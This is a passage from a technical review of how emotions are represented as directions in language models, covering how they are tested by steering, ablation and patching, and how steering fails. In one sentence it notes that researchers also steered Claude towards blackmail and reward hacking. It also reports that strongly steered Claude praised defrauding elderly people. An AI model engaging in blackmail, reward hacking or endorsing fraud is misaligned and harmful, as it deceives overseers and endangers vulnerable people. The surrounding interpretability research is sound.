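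Arousal, the less stable of the two axes, therefore provides better evidence than valence that the model combines words into something beyond the individual words. This evidence is incomplete because the figures cover only the second component, and arousal in the embeddings could be spread over other components, as it is in some of Gemma's layers.

Emotion vectors are arranged very similarly across models, but much of this similarity could come from the vocabulary of the stories. Hollowell took the emotion vectors from one Gemma model, found the rotation and overall scaling that best mapped four-fifths of them onto their counterparts in another model, and applied this map to the rest. Across all fifteen pairs of models, with each emotion left out once, only one emotion failed to land closest to its own counterpart. Maps between the models' embedding tables, which use none of the models' layers,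 had no failures. A method that only compares the words in the stories also matched 88% of emotions correctly between two sets of stories on different topics.

Hollowell also checked whether emotions with similar vectors respond to the same words in natural text. Across all pairs of emotions, cosine similarity and joint activation had a correlation of 0.91. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an activation that projects strongly onto one of two nearly parallel vectors will also project strongly onto the other, almost regardless of what the vectors represent.

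### Two axes and 171 directions

Claude's first two components account for only about 41% of the variance among the emotion vectors, so most of the differences among the emotions lie outside the valence-arousal plane. Each emotion can therefore still have its own direction. If every emotion were just a mixture of valence and arousal, the direction for fear would contain nothing specific to fear.

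Suppose fear is the vector (−3, 2, 4, 0) and anger is (−3, 2, 0, 4), where the first two coordinates are valence and arousal. On the valence-arousal map, both are at (−3, 2), as close as the circumplex would put them. But the full vectors have a cosine similarity of 13/29, or 0.45, so they are 63 degrees apart. Valence and arousal account for 45% of each vector's squared length, and the rest lies along a coordinate where the other vector is zero.

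One way to count how many directions matter is the participation ratio. If the components have variances λ_1, λ_2 and so on, it is

(λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …)

The ratio is 1 if one component has all the variance, and *k* if *k* components share it equally. For the base versions of Gemma 2, Hollowell obtained 6.9 at 2B, 7.3 at 9B and 8.4 at 27B. Choi and Weber found about 17 for Gemma-2-9B, but their figure comes from classifier accuracies, and they think noise contributes to it. By either estimate, the emotions vary along more than two directions but far fewer than 171.

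Many of the 171 vectors are therefore near duplicates. In Gemma 2 27B, "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Each word can still have its own direction, because the linear representation hypothesis doesn't require the directions for different concepts to be perpendicular. A researcher can check whether the "afraid" vector contains anything specific to fear by projecting out the valence and arousal axes and testing whether the remainder still separates frightened texts from angry ones. In the example, the projection leaves (0, 0, 4, 0) for fear and (0, 0, 0, 4) for anger, which are perpendicular.

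## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A fear direction can separate frightened texts from calm ones, and have the expected valence and arousal, without affecting anything the model writes. The residual stream holds what earlier layers have added to it, including information irrelevant to the current task. If a model is counting the words in a sad letter, its activations will probably differ from those for a cheerful letter, although the count doesn't depend on the mood. Hollowell left steering and ablation of Gemma's emotion vectors to later work, so the replication doesn't establish whether Gemma uses them.

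*Amnesic Probing* (2020) raised this objection to probes in general and proposed removing a property from the activations to see whether the model gets worse at its task. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), *Amnesic Probing* concluded from those experiments that a probe's accuracy doesn't correlate with how important the property is to the task.

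### Three interventions

Let z be some measure of the output, such as the logit of "great" minus the logit of "terrible". Let **g** be the gradient of z, which gives the effect on z of a small step in each coordinate of the activation h. If **u** is a unit emotion direction and h′ is the activation on another text, the three main interventions are:

| Intervention | New activation | Approximate change in z |
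| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering | h + α**u** | α (**g**·**u**) |
| Directional ablation | h − (**u**·h) **u** | −(**u**·h) (**g**·**u**) |
| Directional patching | h + (**u**·h′ − **u**·h) **u** | (**u**·h′ − **u**·h) (**g**·**u**) |

All three effects depend on **g**·**u**, which measures how strongly the output responds to the direction. If it is zero, a small change along **u** doesn't affect the output, even if a probe can read the emotion there accurately. The other factor is the size of the change, which the experimenter chooses in steering and the model's own activations determine in ablation and patching.

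Steering can show that a shift along **u** is enough to change the output, but not that ordinary texts ever produce such a shift. Patching is more informative because it uses only values that the projection takes on real texts. If patching works, the natural difference between two texts along **u** is enough to change the output. Ablation, like the termination test of Zou and colleagues, tests whether the direction is necessary.

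Suppose the projection on a sadness direction is about 8 for sad texts and 2 for calm ones. Patching replaces the 8 from a sad text with the 2 from a calm one. Ablation sets the projection to 0, a value that neither kind of text produces, so ablation might disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to sadness. Setting the projection to the average, 5, would avoid this.

A drop in performance after ablation could also result from general damage to the model. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes comparing this drop with the drop after removing the same amount of random information. It also describes a recovery test like that of Zou and colleagues. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes judging an intervention by its completeness (whether it fully changes the target property) and its selectivity (whether it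 leaves other properties alone).

Removing a direction tests whether the model uses it only if the performance measured is the model's own. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) removed a valence direction at every layer and token of three models. Accuracy at classifying movie-review sentences fell by 5.5 percentage points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points on average. But the classifier was a separate logistic regression trained on the unaltered activations, so the drop shows that the valence direction overlaps with what a probe reads, not that the model uses it. When Radwan instead steered along the direction, the sentiment of the output shifted accordingly in Llama and Mistral models but not in Qwen or Gemma models, even though the largest ablation effect had been in a Qwen model.

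### How large a push is

Researchers often give steering strength as a fraction of the typical norm of the residual stream. At strength 0.05 and a norm of 100, the added vector has length 5. If the activation is perpendicular to it, the new norm is √(100² + 5²) ≈ 100.1, and the activation turns by arctan(5/100), or about 3 degrees. At strength 0.5, the added vector has length 50, the norm rises to about 112, and the activation turns by about 27 degrees.

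The cosine similarities in the Claude study reached only about 0.08, which corresponds to a projection of 8 for an activation of norm 100. A push of 5, which rotates such an activation by about three degrees, is therefore comparable to the natural variation, while a push of 50 is about six times the largest natural projection.

The number of steered layers matters as much as the strength at each one. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes steering at strengths of only 0.005 to 0.05, but at every layer. Over 24 layers, additions of 0.05 would total 1.2 times the norm if the norm stayed constant, the vectors pointed the same way and no layer counteracted them.

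Models also differ in how much they respond to steering. Sun and colleagues had to steer Qwen3 models about seven times as strongly as Llama to change refusals by the same amount. Radwan might therefore have failed to steer the Qwen models because the steering was too weak.

### Patching sentiment in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues used patching to test their sentiment directions in the open model Pythia-1.4b. They took pairs of texts with opposite sentiment and replaced one text's projection onto the direction with the other's. They then measured how far this moved the gap between the logits for a positive and a negative word towards its value for the other text, with 100% meaning it moved all the way. They also counted how often the patch changed which word had the higher logit.

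They computed the directions from adjectives in their templated reviews. The tests used templates with new adjectives, as well as 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real movie reviews. These are the scores in percent at each method's best layer:

| Direction | Gap, templates | Gap, real reviews | Flips, templates | Flips, real reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
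| Mean difference | 73.9 | 27.5 | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| Logistic regression | 71.1 | 30.8 | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| K-means | 67.2 | 22.1 | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| Principal component | 62.7 | 17.8 | 72.7 | 12.3 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 109.8 | 47.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Random | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The mean-difference direction accounts for most of the effect when the sentiment comes from words like "incredible" and "horrible" in a fixed sentence, but for only about a quarter of it on real reviews. Pythia must therefore distinguish good reviews from bad ones mostly along other directions, although Tigges and colleagues kept only phrases that the model had classified correctly.

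The random direction is a weak baseline. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part sum, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. Pythia-1.4b has 2,048 dimensions, so a random direction accounts on average for 1/2,048 of the effect, or about 0.05%. Almost any direction with some connection to the reviews would account for more. A direction computed in the same way for another property, such as whether the film is a comedy, would be a stronger baseline.

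The same result helps explain how DAS can score 110%. Patching one direction can have a larger effect than replacing the entire activation if patching the rest of the activation moves the output the opposite way. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example in two dimensions. Suppose the activations for two texts differ by (1, 0), and the gradient **g** is (1, 1). Replacing the whole activation changes z by 1, and so does patching along (1, 0). But patching along (0.92, 0.38), which lies halfway between the difference and the gradient, changes z by 1.21. This patch adds (0.85, 0.35) to the activation, so it changes the second coordinate, even though that coordinate is identical in the two texts.

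In a more extreme case, **g** is (0, 1), so the output doesn't depend on the only coordinate in which the texts differ. Replacing the whole activation then has no effect, but patching along (0.71, 0.71) changes z by 0.5. An experimenter who saw only that change would wrongly conclude that the model uses the direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this as an illusion, in which a direction combines a part that varies between texts but doesn't affect the output with a dormant part that could affect the output but doesn't normally vary.

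DAS tends to find such tilted directions because its training rewards larger effects. In six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS with a similar objective on the templated reviews and patched the last activation before the output. Patching along the learned direction had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of replacing the whole activation. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the whole activation.

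The DAS scores of 110% and 47% are therefore poor evidence that DAS isolates sentiment better than the other methods. The mean difference is more trustworthy in this respect because its calculation doesn't select for a large effect on the output.

### Preferences in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors affect which activities Claude says it prefers. They wrote 64 activities, asked Claude to choose between the two activities in every ordered pair (64 × 63 = 4,032 questions), and compared the logits for the answers "A" and "B". From these comparisons they calculated an Elo rating for each activity, with higher ratings indicating stronger preference. Explaining complex science in simple terms scored 2,395, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people 583.

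They also asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and projected its activations at the words describing the activity onto the emotion vectors. Across the 64 activities, Elo ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with the "blissful" projection and −0.74 with the "hostile" one.

For the intervention, they split the activities into two halves and repeated the choices, adding an emotion vector at strength 0.5 in the middle layers wherever the prompt mentioned an activity from one half. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' Elo ratings by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that gained 212 points would be chosen 77% of the time over one it had previously tied with, and an activity that lost 303 would be chosen 15% of the time.

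They did this with 35 vectors. The correlation between a vector's projections and the original ratings predicted how much steering with that vector would change the ratings (r = 0.85). This is better evidence than either individual shift. The steering had the same relative strength for every vector, so if it had merely disrupted the model, there would be no reason for its effects to match correlations measured without steering.

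However, a single valence direction could produce much of the pattern, because a vector's correlation with the ratings is closely related to the valence of its emotion (r = 0.76). The 35 vectors are therefore far from 35 independent tests, and the experiment gives little reason to think that Claude's choices depend on what distinguishes, say, fear from anger.

A strength of 0.5 may also have been too high. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with the "blissful" vector and asked it to describe defrauding elderly people. It declined at strength 0.1, but at 0.3 it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5 it no longer mentioned the fraud and wrote about making someone's day brighter. Some of the Elo gain in the preference experiment could therefore have come from Claude's answers depending less on the activity it was rating.

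The effect of steering also differed by layer. For the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors, it was strong in the middle layers and weak in the others, even though the correlation between projections and ratings was about the same at every layer. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that attention heads in the middle layers may read the emotion at the words describing each activity when Claude picks an answer.

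### Changing the tone of a text

Steering can also change the emotion that a model expresses. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude complete an answer beginning "He feels", with no information about who he was. Each of 12 emotion vectors made its own emotion word more likely and the others less likely. When the answer began "I feel" instead, related words also became more likely, and the completions were less emotional. With the "angry" vector, for example, Claude wrote that it was functioning properly. They also checked whether the vectors brought in events from the original stories by asking what had just happened. Claude still replied that it had no context. (The same researchers steered conduct such as blackmail and reward hacking as well.)

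Sun and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along their valence and arousal axes. They used 130 emotionally neutral prompts, such as "Describe someone opening a letter", and added the vectors at every layer and token. A trained model, VAD-BERT, rated the responses from 1 to 5. Without steering, the averages were 3.05 for valence and 3.29 for arousal. These are the largest changes they report:

| Steering | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
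| --- | --- | --- |
| Towards pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Towards unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Towards activated | negligible | +0.50 |
| Towards subdued | negligible | −0.16 |

Steering along the valence axis can make text more pleasant or more unpleasant. Steering up the arousal axis excites the text much more than steering down calms it, and steering towards pleasant text raises arousal almost as much as steering up the arousal axis does. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the link between strong valence and high arousal, which also gives some maps of emotion their V shape. The best evidence for a separate arousal axis is that steering along it barely changes valence.

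The layer again affects what one can conclude, because steering at the final layer can't show that any later layer uses the direction. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (Yong, Chang and colleagues, 2026) added emotion vectors at the final layer of three models. With the strongest steering, the average intensity of eight emotions rose from about 70 to between 83 and 86 on a scale that apparently runs to 100. But only a rescaling and the unembedding follow the final layer, so adding a fixed vector there changes each word's score by much the same amount whatever the text is about. This can still be a practical way to make text more emotional.

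### Who judges, and whether the text makes sense

A steering experiment needs a measure of its effect that is independent of the steering vector. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* measures, among other things, how much the projection on the target emotion increases after steering. Steering guarantees this increase, so it can't be evidence about the model's behavior.

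Automatic ratings of the text are better, but some can give nonsense a high score. Besides VAD-BERT, Sun and colleagues used VADER, which scores sentiment with a list of words and could rate a meaningless string of cheerful words as very positive. Yong and colleagues had a language model rate the text and compared its scores with people's.

Choi and Weber had three people rate text steered between joy and anger without telling them the intended emotion. All three recognized it. The joyful text remained fluent. The angry text was incoherent, mostly garbled profanity, but a classifier that measured only anger would have scored it as a success.

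Strong steering can make a model's output incoherent, so a test at a single high strength is hard to interpret. In their experiments on refusals, Sun and colleagues found that less than 2% of Llama's output was abnormal at strengths up to 0.20. At the maximum strength of 0.45, 29% to 71% was abnormal when they steered along the arousal axis, and 84% to 94% when they steered towards negative valence. The largest changes in tone also occur near the maximum strength. If outputs for the neutral prompts broke down as often, much of the −0.73 for unpleasant text would be due to broken output. The effect at 0.20 would be a better measure of control.

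Averages can also hide irregular results. In Yong and colleagues' results for Llama, the average score rises steadily with steering strength, but the disgust score goes from 51 without steering to 62, then 54, then 63.

### Fifty random directions

Adding a random vector of the same length can also change the output, so an effect may not be specific to the emotion vector even when the text is coherent and the judge is good. Sun and colleagues used random vectors as a control for refusals and sycophancy and found that they had very little effect, but they don't report this control for tone.

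Khan and colleagues made the comparison in two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They subtracted the average of their four unpleasant emotion vectors from the average of the four pleasant ones to get a valence direction. They also made a "denoised" version by removing directions common in neutral text, as in the Claude study. They then steered the models at 1%, 2.5% or 5% of each token's activation norm while the models classified movie reviews and tweets as positive or negative.

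The measure was the log-probability of the answer "positive" minus that of "negative". Khan and colleagues both added and subtracted each direction and took half the difference between the results, which cancels any disturbance that has the same effect either way. These are the responses at 5%, with the absolute values for 50 random directions:

| Model and texts | Raw valence | Denoised valence | Median random | Strongest random |
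| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B, reviews | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 3B, reviews | 0.34 | 1.21 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 0.5B, tweets | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 3B, tweets | 0.28 | 1.21 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

The raw direction produced a larger response than the median random direction in every row, but it never beat the strongest one. If we had compared it with only one or two random directions, it would often have looked like a real effect. The denoised direction beat all 50 random directions at every strength. A direction with no special connection to sentiment would have about a 1 in 51 chance of doing that in a given test. The responses grew in proportion to strength, as the formula for small pushes predicts. For the smaller model on reviews, the denoised direction gave responses of 0.16, 0.40 and 0.80.

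The raw direction probably did badly because little of it pointed towards sentiment. When the total length of the push is fixed, a larger irrelevant component leaves a smaller push towards sentiment. In both models, a single component accounted for more than 99% of the variance on neutral text. Denoising raised the valence direction's cosine similarity with the direction from negative to positive texts from between 0.04 and 0.23 to between 0.55 and 0.72.

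Khan and colleagues also removed the entire seven-dimensional space that the eight raw emotion vectors span. On tweets, both models' accuracy fell from about 87% to 78%, while removing seven random dimensions lowered it by less than one percentage point. But activations are much larger along the emotion vectors than along random ones, so removing the emotion space took out more of the activations' squared length than removing a random space did, 6 times as much in the smaller model and 23 times as much in the larger one.

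They therefore removed only a fraction of the emotion component, to make the two changes equally large. Removing this fraction lowered the score by 2.4 points more than removing a random space in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger one. On reviews, the extra losses were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

This comparison is probably too strict. The squared size of the change grows with the square of the fraction removed, so matching it means removing roughly 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one. Because most of the information stays in place, matched removal understates how much the models depend on the emotion space, while full removal exaggerates it.

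On tweets, a probe given only the eight emotion projections reached 89% to 91% accuracy. Without the emotion space, the models still got 78% right, compared with 50% from guessing, so they must also use other information about sentiment. The information they lost may not be specific to emotion, because the emotion space contains 41% to 67% of the squared length of the direction from negative to positive texts. Khan and colleagues therefore don't claim to have found a uniquely emotional mechanism.

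## Where a single direction fails

Adding a fear vector may fail to make a model's text more fearful for at least three reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy. The model may represent fear in two or more dimensions, so that no single direction captures it. It may encode fear in a form that linear methods can't isolate. Or adding the vector may increase fear on average but have little effect on many individual texts, or make them less fearful.

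### Circles for days and months

Days of the week are the standard example of a concept that doesn't fit on a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar features from sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In one group, the activations for the seven days formed a circle in calendar order, and in another, the twelve months did the same.

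On such a circle, "one day later" has no single direction. Suppose the circle has radius 1, Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days follow at equal angles. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), while the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87), which points almost the opposite way. The seven steps add up to zero, so their average is the zero vector. Projecting onto the direction of Monday doesn't identify the day either, because Tuesday and Sunday get the same value.

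Any two unrelated directions span a plane, so being two-dimensional doesn't make a feature special. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. A feature for latitude and longitude could split in the first way, and one for dog breeds in the second. Real features meet this definition only to a degree, so the team scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features by how irreducible they looked. The groups for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Few of the other groups were interpretable, and the team couldn't determine why.

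Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation at the day's name to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 questions correctly, so having the circles doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with them.

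Lee and colleagues count these circles as counterexamples to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. They are counterexamples if "linear" means one-dimensional, but Engels and colleagues accept that the circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace. Yao and colleagues add that an invertible matrix maps planes to planes, just as it maps lines to lines, so a claim about a plane still holds after a change of coordinates, as a claim about a line does. A researcher can still read the day with a two-output linear probe and patch it by replacing two coordinates instead of one.

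### Does any emotion need a plane?

Representing both valence and arousal takes two dimensions, but each seems to have a usable direction of its own. Sun and colleagues had to combine several principal components to match arousal ratings in Llama. A weighted sum of components is still a single direction, though, and steering along it barely changed valence.

The valence-arousal plane might still be irreducible. If emotions form a ring, valence and arousal aren't independent, because the most pleasant and most unpleasant emotions all have middling arousal. But irreducibility is defined by how activations vary across texts, and the ring in Llama consists of 27 averages. Settling the question would require applying the irreducibility test to activations from thousands of emotional texts.

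Intensity may be a better candidate for a feature that a single direction fails to capture. A model might represent it as distance from neutral, so that a stronger joy moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and a stronger grief from (−1, 0) to (−2, 0). These steps point in opposite directions, so no fixed vector makes both emotions stronger. Zou and colleagues' conditional amplification would work here, because it pushes each activation further to the side it is already on. This is only a possibility, and the link between strong emotion and high arousal suggests that intensity has at least a partial direction. Lee and colleagues list days, months, numbers and the periodic table among their counterexamples, but no emotion.

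### A code that uses magnitude

A circle only requires more directions, but some networks store information in a way that no set of directions can separate. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them. At the end of the input, a single vector had to hold the whole sequence.

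The smallest networks stored each token along the same direction wherever it appeared, and marked its position by scale. In a toy version with two symbols, "b" adds 1 in first position, 0.1 in second and 0.01 in third, while "a" adds nothing, so "abb" becomes 0.11 and "bab" becomes 1.01. The second token is "b" if the total is 0.1, 0.11, 1.1 or 1.11, and "a" if it is 0, 0.01, 1 or 1.01. No single threshold separates these two lists, so a linear method can't identify the second token. The network can still recover the sequence by outputting the largest part, subtracting it and reading what remains, which is why Csordás and colleagues compare the code to an onion.

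They tested three hypotheses by trying to change stored tokens without disturbing the others. These are the percentages of sequences that came out as intended, by the number of dimensions in the network's vector:

| Assumed code | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbors | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
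| A scale for each position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

All the networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly, so the zeros don't reflect a failure to learn the task. The last row is less informative for large networks, because the scale-based edits worked on them even though they had linear subspaces. Small and large networks probably differ because of space, since thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, which is a lot for 64 dimensions but not for 1,024. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models face similar pressure because they have far more features than dimensions, but didn't test any transformers.

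A code like this might represent two people's anger along one direction, adding 10 if the speaker is angry and 1 if the listener is. The listener would be angry at 1 and 11 but not at 0 or 10, so a linear probe could not separate the two cases. Adding 1 when the listener was already angry would give 2 or 12, which have no meaning in this code.

The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude don't seem to be encoded by magnitude, because those for the present speaker and the other speaker are nearly perpendicular. The researchers did suggest that a non-linear code might be one reason their probe found no lasting mood. But the probe's failure doesn't show what code the model uses, and no one has yet found an emotion encoded by magnitude.

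### Right on average, wrong for a third of inputs

The best-documented problem arises even when a direction exists and works on average. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested mean-difference vectors on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about an assistant's personality and opinions. Each question had one answer that showed the target behavior and one that didn't. For each question, they measured

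m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

while adding the vector with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, and took the slope of m against the multiplier. A positive slope means that steering works as intended. In Llama-2-7b-Chat, the slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half were negative.

Some of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that "A" and "B" were the matching answer equally often, and likewise for "Yes" and "No". This keeps the letter or word out of the steering vector, but steering still worked better towards one letter or word than the other, and the favored one differed between datasets.

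The size of the effect depended more on the dataset than on the model. Across datasets, average slopes in Llama and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat had a rank correlation of 0.77. Vectors that worked with the original prompts also tended to work when Tan and colleagues added instructions for or against the behavior, with correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. But they transferred less well between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved differently. This is a problem because people usually steer a model to make it do something it otherwise wouldn't.

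Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, followed up with 36 of these datasets, again in Llama-2-7b-Chat. They computed vectors from seven types of prompt, with 250 training examples and 500 test questions for each combination of prompt type and dataset. Vectors from every prompt type had the intended effect on average, but they shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of the test questions. In individual datasets, that share ranged from 3% to 50%.

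Different kinds of prompts produced vectors for the same behavior with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no kind was clearly best. The vectors differed partly because some prompts ended with the answer and others stopped just before it. A low similarity between two researchers' fear vectors doesn't prove that either would steer badly.

None of these datasets is about expressing emotion, and choosing between two answers is a narrower test than writing free text. But most emotion steering results are averages, which could hide the same problem. If steering raises the fear score of two texts by 3 points each and lowers that of a third by 1, the average gain is still about 1.7.

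### Predicting which vectors will work

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict success. One is how closely the individual difference vectors agree with their mean. The other is how well the two groups separate along the mean-difference direction, which they measure with the discriminability index:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the means of the two groups' projections, and s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations. If the projections are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies about 2% of texts when d′ is 4 and 31% when it is 1. Steering had larger effects on datasets with higher agreement and higher d′, and it had the opposite of the intended effect on fewer of their questions.

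*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) reports a larger test, with six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets. The best predictor of the steering slope was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two groups. Its correlation with the slope was 0.76, and still 0.74 after differences between datasets were removed. The ratio might therefore help in choosing a layer as well as in deciding whether to steer at all. Average agreement with the mean predicted the slope nearly as well.

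In simulated activations with a known true direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction. This suggests that many steering vectors fail because they estimate the true direction poorly. But the evidence from real models is correlational and again comes only from multiple-choice questions.

### What a cosine of 0.3 means

A researcher can check agreement before doing any steering. Take *n* pairs of frightened and calm texts, subtract the activations within each pair and scale each difference to length 1. Call the results d_1 to d_n, their average pairwise cosine c, and their mean **m**. Then

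‖**m**‖² = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j d_i·d_j = c + (1 − c)/n

because *n* of the n² products pair a vector with itself and equal 1, while the others average c. The average dot product of the differences with **m** is also ‖**m**‖². Dividing by ‖**m**‖ gives their average cosine with the mean direction:

average cosine = ‖**m**‖ = √(c + (1 − c)/n)

If c is 0.09 and the sample is large, the average cosine between a difference and the mean direction is √0.09 = 0.3. A typical difference is then about 73 degrees from the mean direction, and only about 9% of its squared length lies along that direction.

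In a small sample, a cosine of 0.3 may mean nothing. Eleven unrelated vectors, with c = 0, have an average cosine with their mean of √(1/11), or about 0.3, because each vector contributes to the mean. The pairwise average doesn't have this bias. It does depend on how the texts are paired, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* points out. Matching each frightened text with a random calm one leaves the mean difference unchanged but usually lowers the cosines, because the topics no longer cancel.

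Even in a large sample, an average pairwise cosine of 0.09 can arise in two very different ways. Every difference might contain the same fear vector plus a lot of unrelated variation, so all the cosines lie near 0.09. Adding the shared vector could then work on every text. Alternatively, half the differences might be (0.3, 0.95) and the other half (0.3, −0.95), perhaps because half the stories are about physical danger and half about embarrassment. The cosines are then 1 within each half and about −0.82 between the halves, which also averages 0.09, but the mean direction omits most of what distinguishes either kind of fear from calm.

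Plotting all the pairwise cosines separates the two cases. Tan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in poorly steerable datasets, where the slopes often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

If steering is unreliable, a plain instruction may work better. Representation engineering did better in most of the comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning that Wehner and colleagues surveyed in 2025, but most of those comparisons came from papers proposing a new steering method. AxBench found that prompting worked better than steering for concrete topics.

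Tan and colleagues note that steering takes up no room in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. But Bartoszcze and colleagues list lower performance and longer computing time among its risks, and Braun and colleagues cite evidence that it modestly reduces performance on other tasks. A fair comparison of methods for emotion would give each one the same texts and report how many moved the wrong way, how many became incoherent and how far the average shifted. It should include a prompt such as "Write this as if you were frightened", since that takes no training data.

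### Following a curve

Some researchers steer along curved paths instead of straight lines. If the natural activations lie on a curved surface, a straight push eventually moves an activation off it. This matters mainly for strong steering. On a circle of radius 10, for example, a push of 1 along the tangent ends 0.05 outside the circle, but a push of 10 ends 4.1 outside.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) compares straight steering with a kernel-based method that follows the shape of the data. On artificial data with curvature adjustable from 0.1 to 20, straight steering broke down beyond a curvature of about 8, while the kernel method remained stable. Because the data were curved by design, this is evidence that the method works on curved data, but not that emotions lie on a curve. Kernel methods typically compare each activation with stored examples, which takes more computation than adding a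 fixed vector.

A fitted curve can be misleading too. Engels and colleagues found that phrases like "very early on Monday" shift the activation towards Sunday, as if the circle of weekdays represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, re-examined this in three models and concluded that the circle looks more like seven separate states. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B smoothly around the circle at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. Steering at layer 28 gave smoother changes, but activations at that layer affect the output much more directly.

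Early and late times caused shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, similar to those caused by irrelevant phrases like "notably dusty". Neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving halfway to the next day changed the train time the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while moving the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

Prompts that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps either. They moved activations towards the center of the circle instead of around it. Weekdays are discrete, so emotions may behave differently. But when researchers steer along a fitted emotion circle, the point midway between two emotions may not represent a mixture of them. Researchers could locate the mixture by measuring activations on texts that express both emotions.

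### Adjusting the push to the input

Another option is to let the change depend on the text, as the contrast vectors of Zou and colleagues do. These vectors improved truthfulness more than a fixed reading vector did, but they required more than three times the usual computation.

A much cheaper method sets the projection to a target value t instead of adding a constant:

h + (t − **u**·h) **u**

With a target of 8, a calm text at 2 and a tense one at 7 both end up at 8, while adding 6 to each would move them to 8 and 13. Setting a target prevents overshooting, but it can't help with a text whose output responds to **u** in the opposite way. Braun and colleagues mention several more flexible methods based on projection matrices, but don't know whether their predictors of success would apply to these methods.

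These are the signs that distinguish the different failures in practice:

| What the researcher sees | Likely explanation | What to try next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One direction confuses some values of the concept, but a subspace separates them all | The concept needs several dimensions | Patch the whole subspace, then test texts with in-between values |
| Linear probes fail and a non-linear probe succeeds | The labels don't match the model's own feature, or the code is non-linear | Change the labels first, as with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, then test a specific code by intervention |
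| Many texts move the wrong way, and the pairwise cosines form separate groups | One label covers several directions | Compute a vector for each group |
| Many texts move the wrong way, and the pairwise cosines are low without forming groups | The estimate is noisy, or texts respond differently to the same push | Match the pairs better, add texts or change the layer, then compare input-dependent steering with a prompt |

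Computing a fear vector from paired texts already produces a difference vector for each pair, so the easiest checks are to plot the cosines between these difference vectors and to count how many test texts became calmer when they should have become more fearful.

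## The attention heads and neurons behind emotion directions

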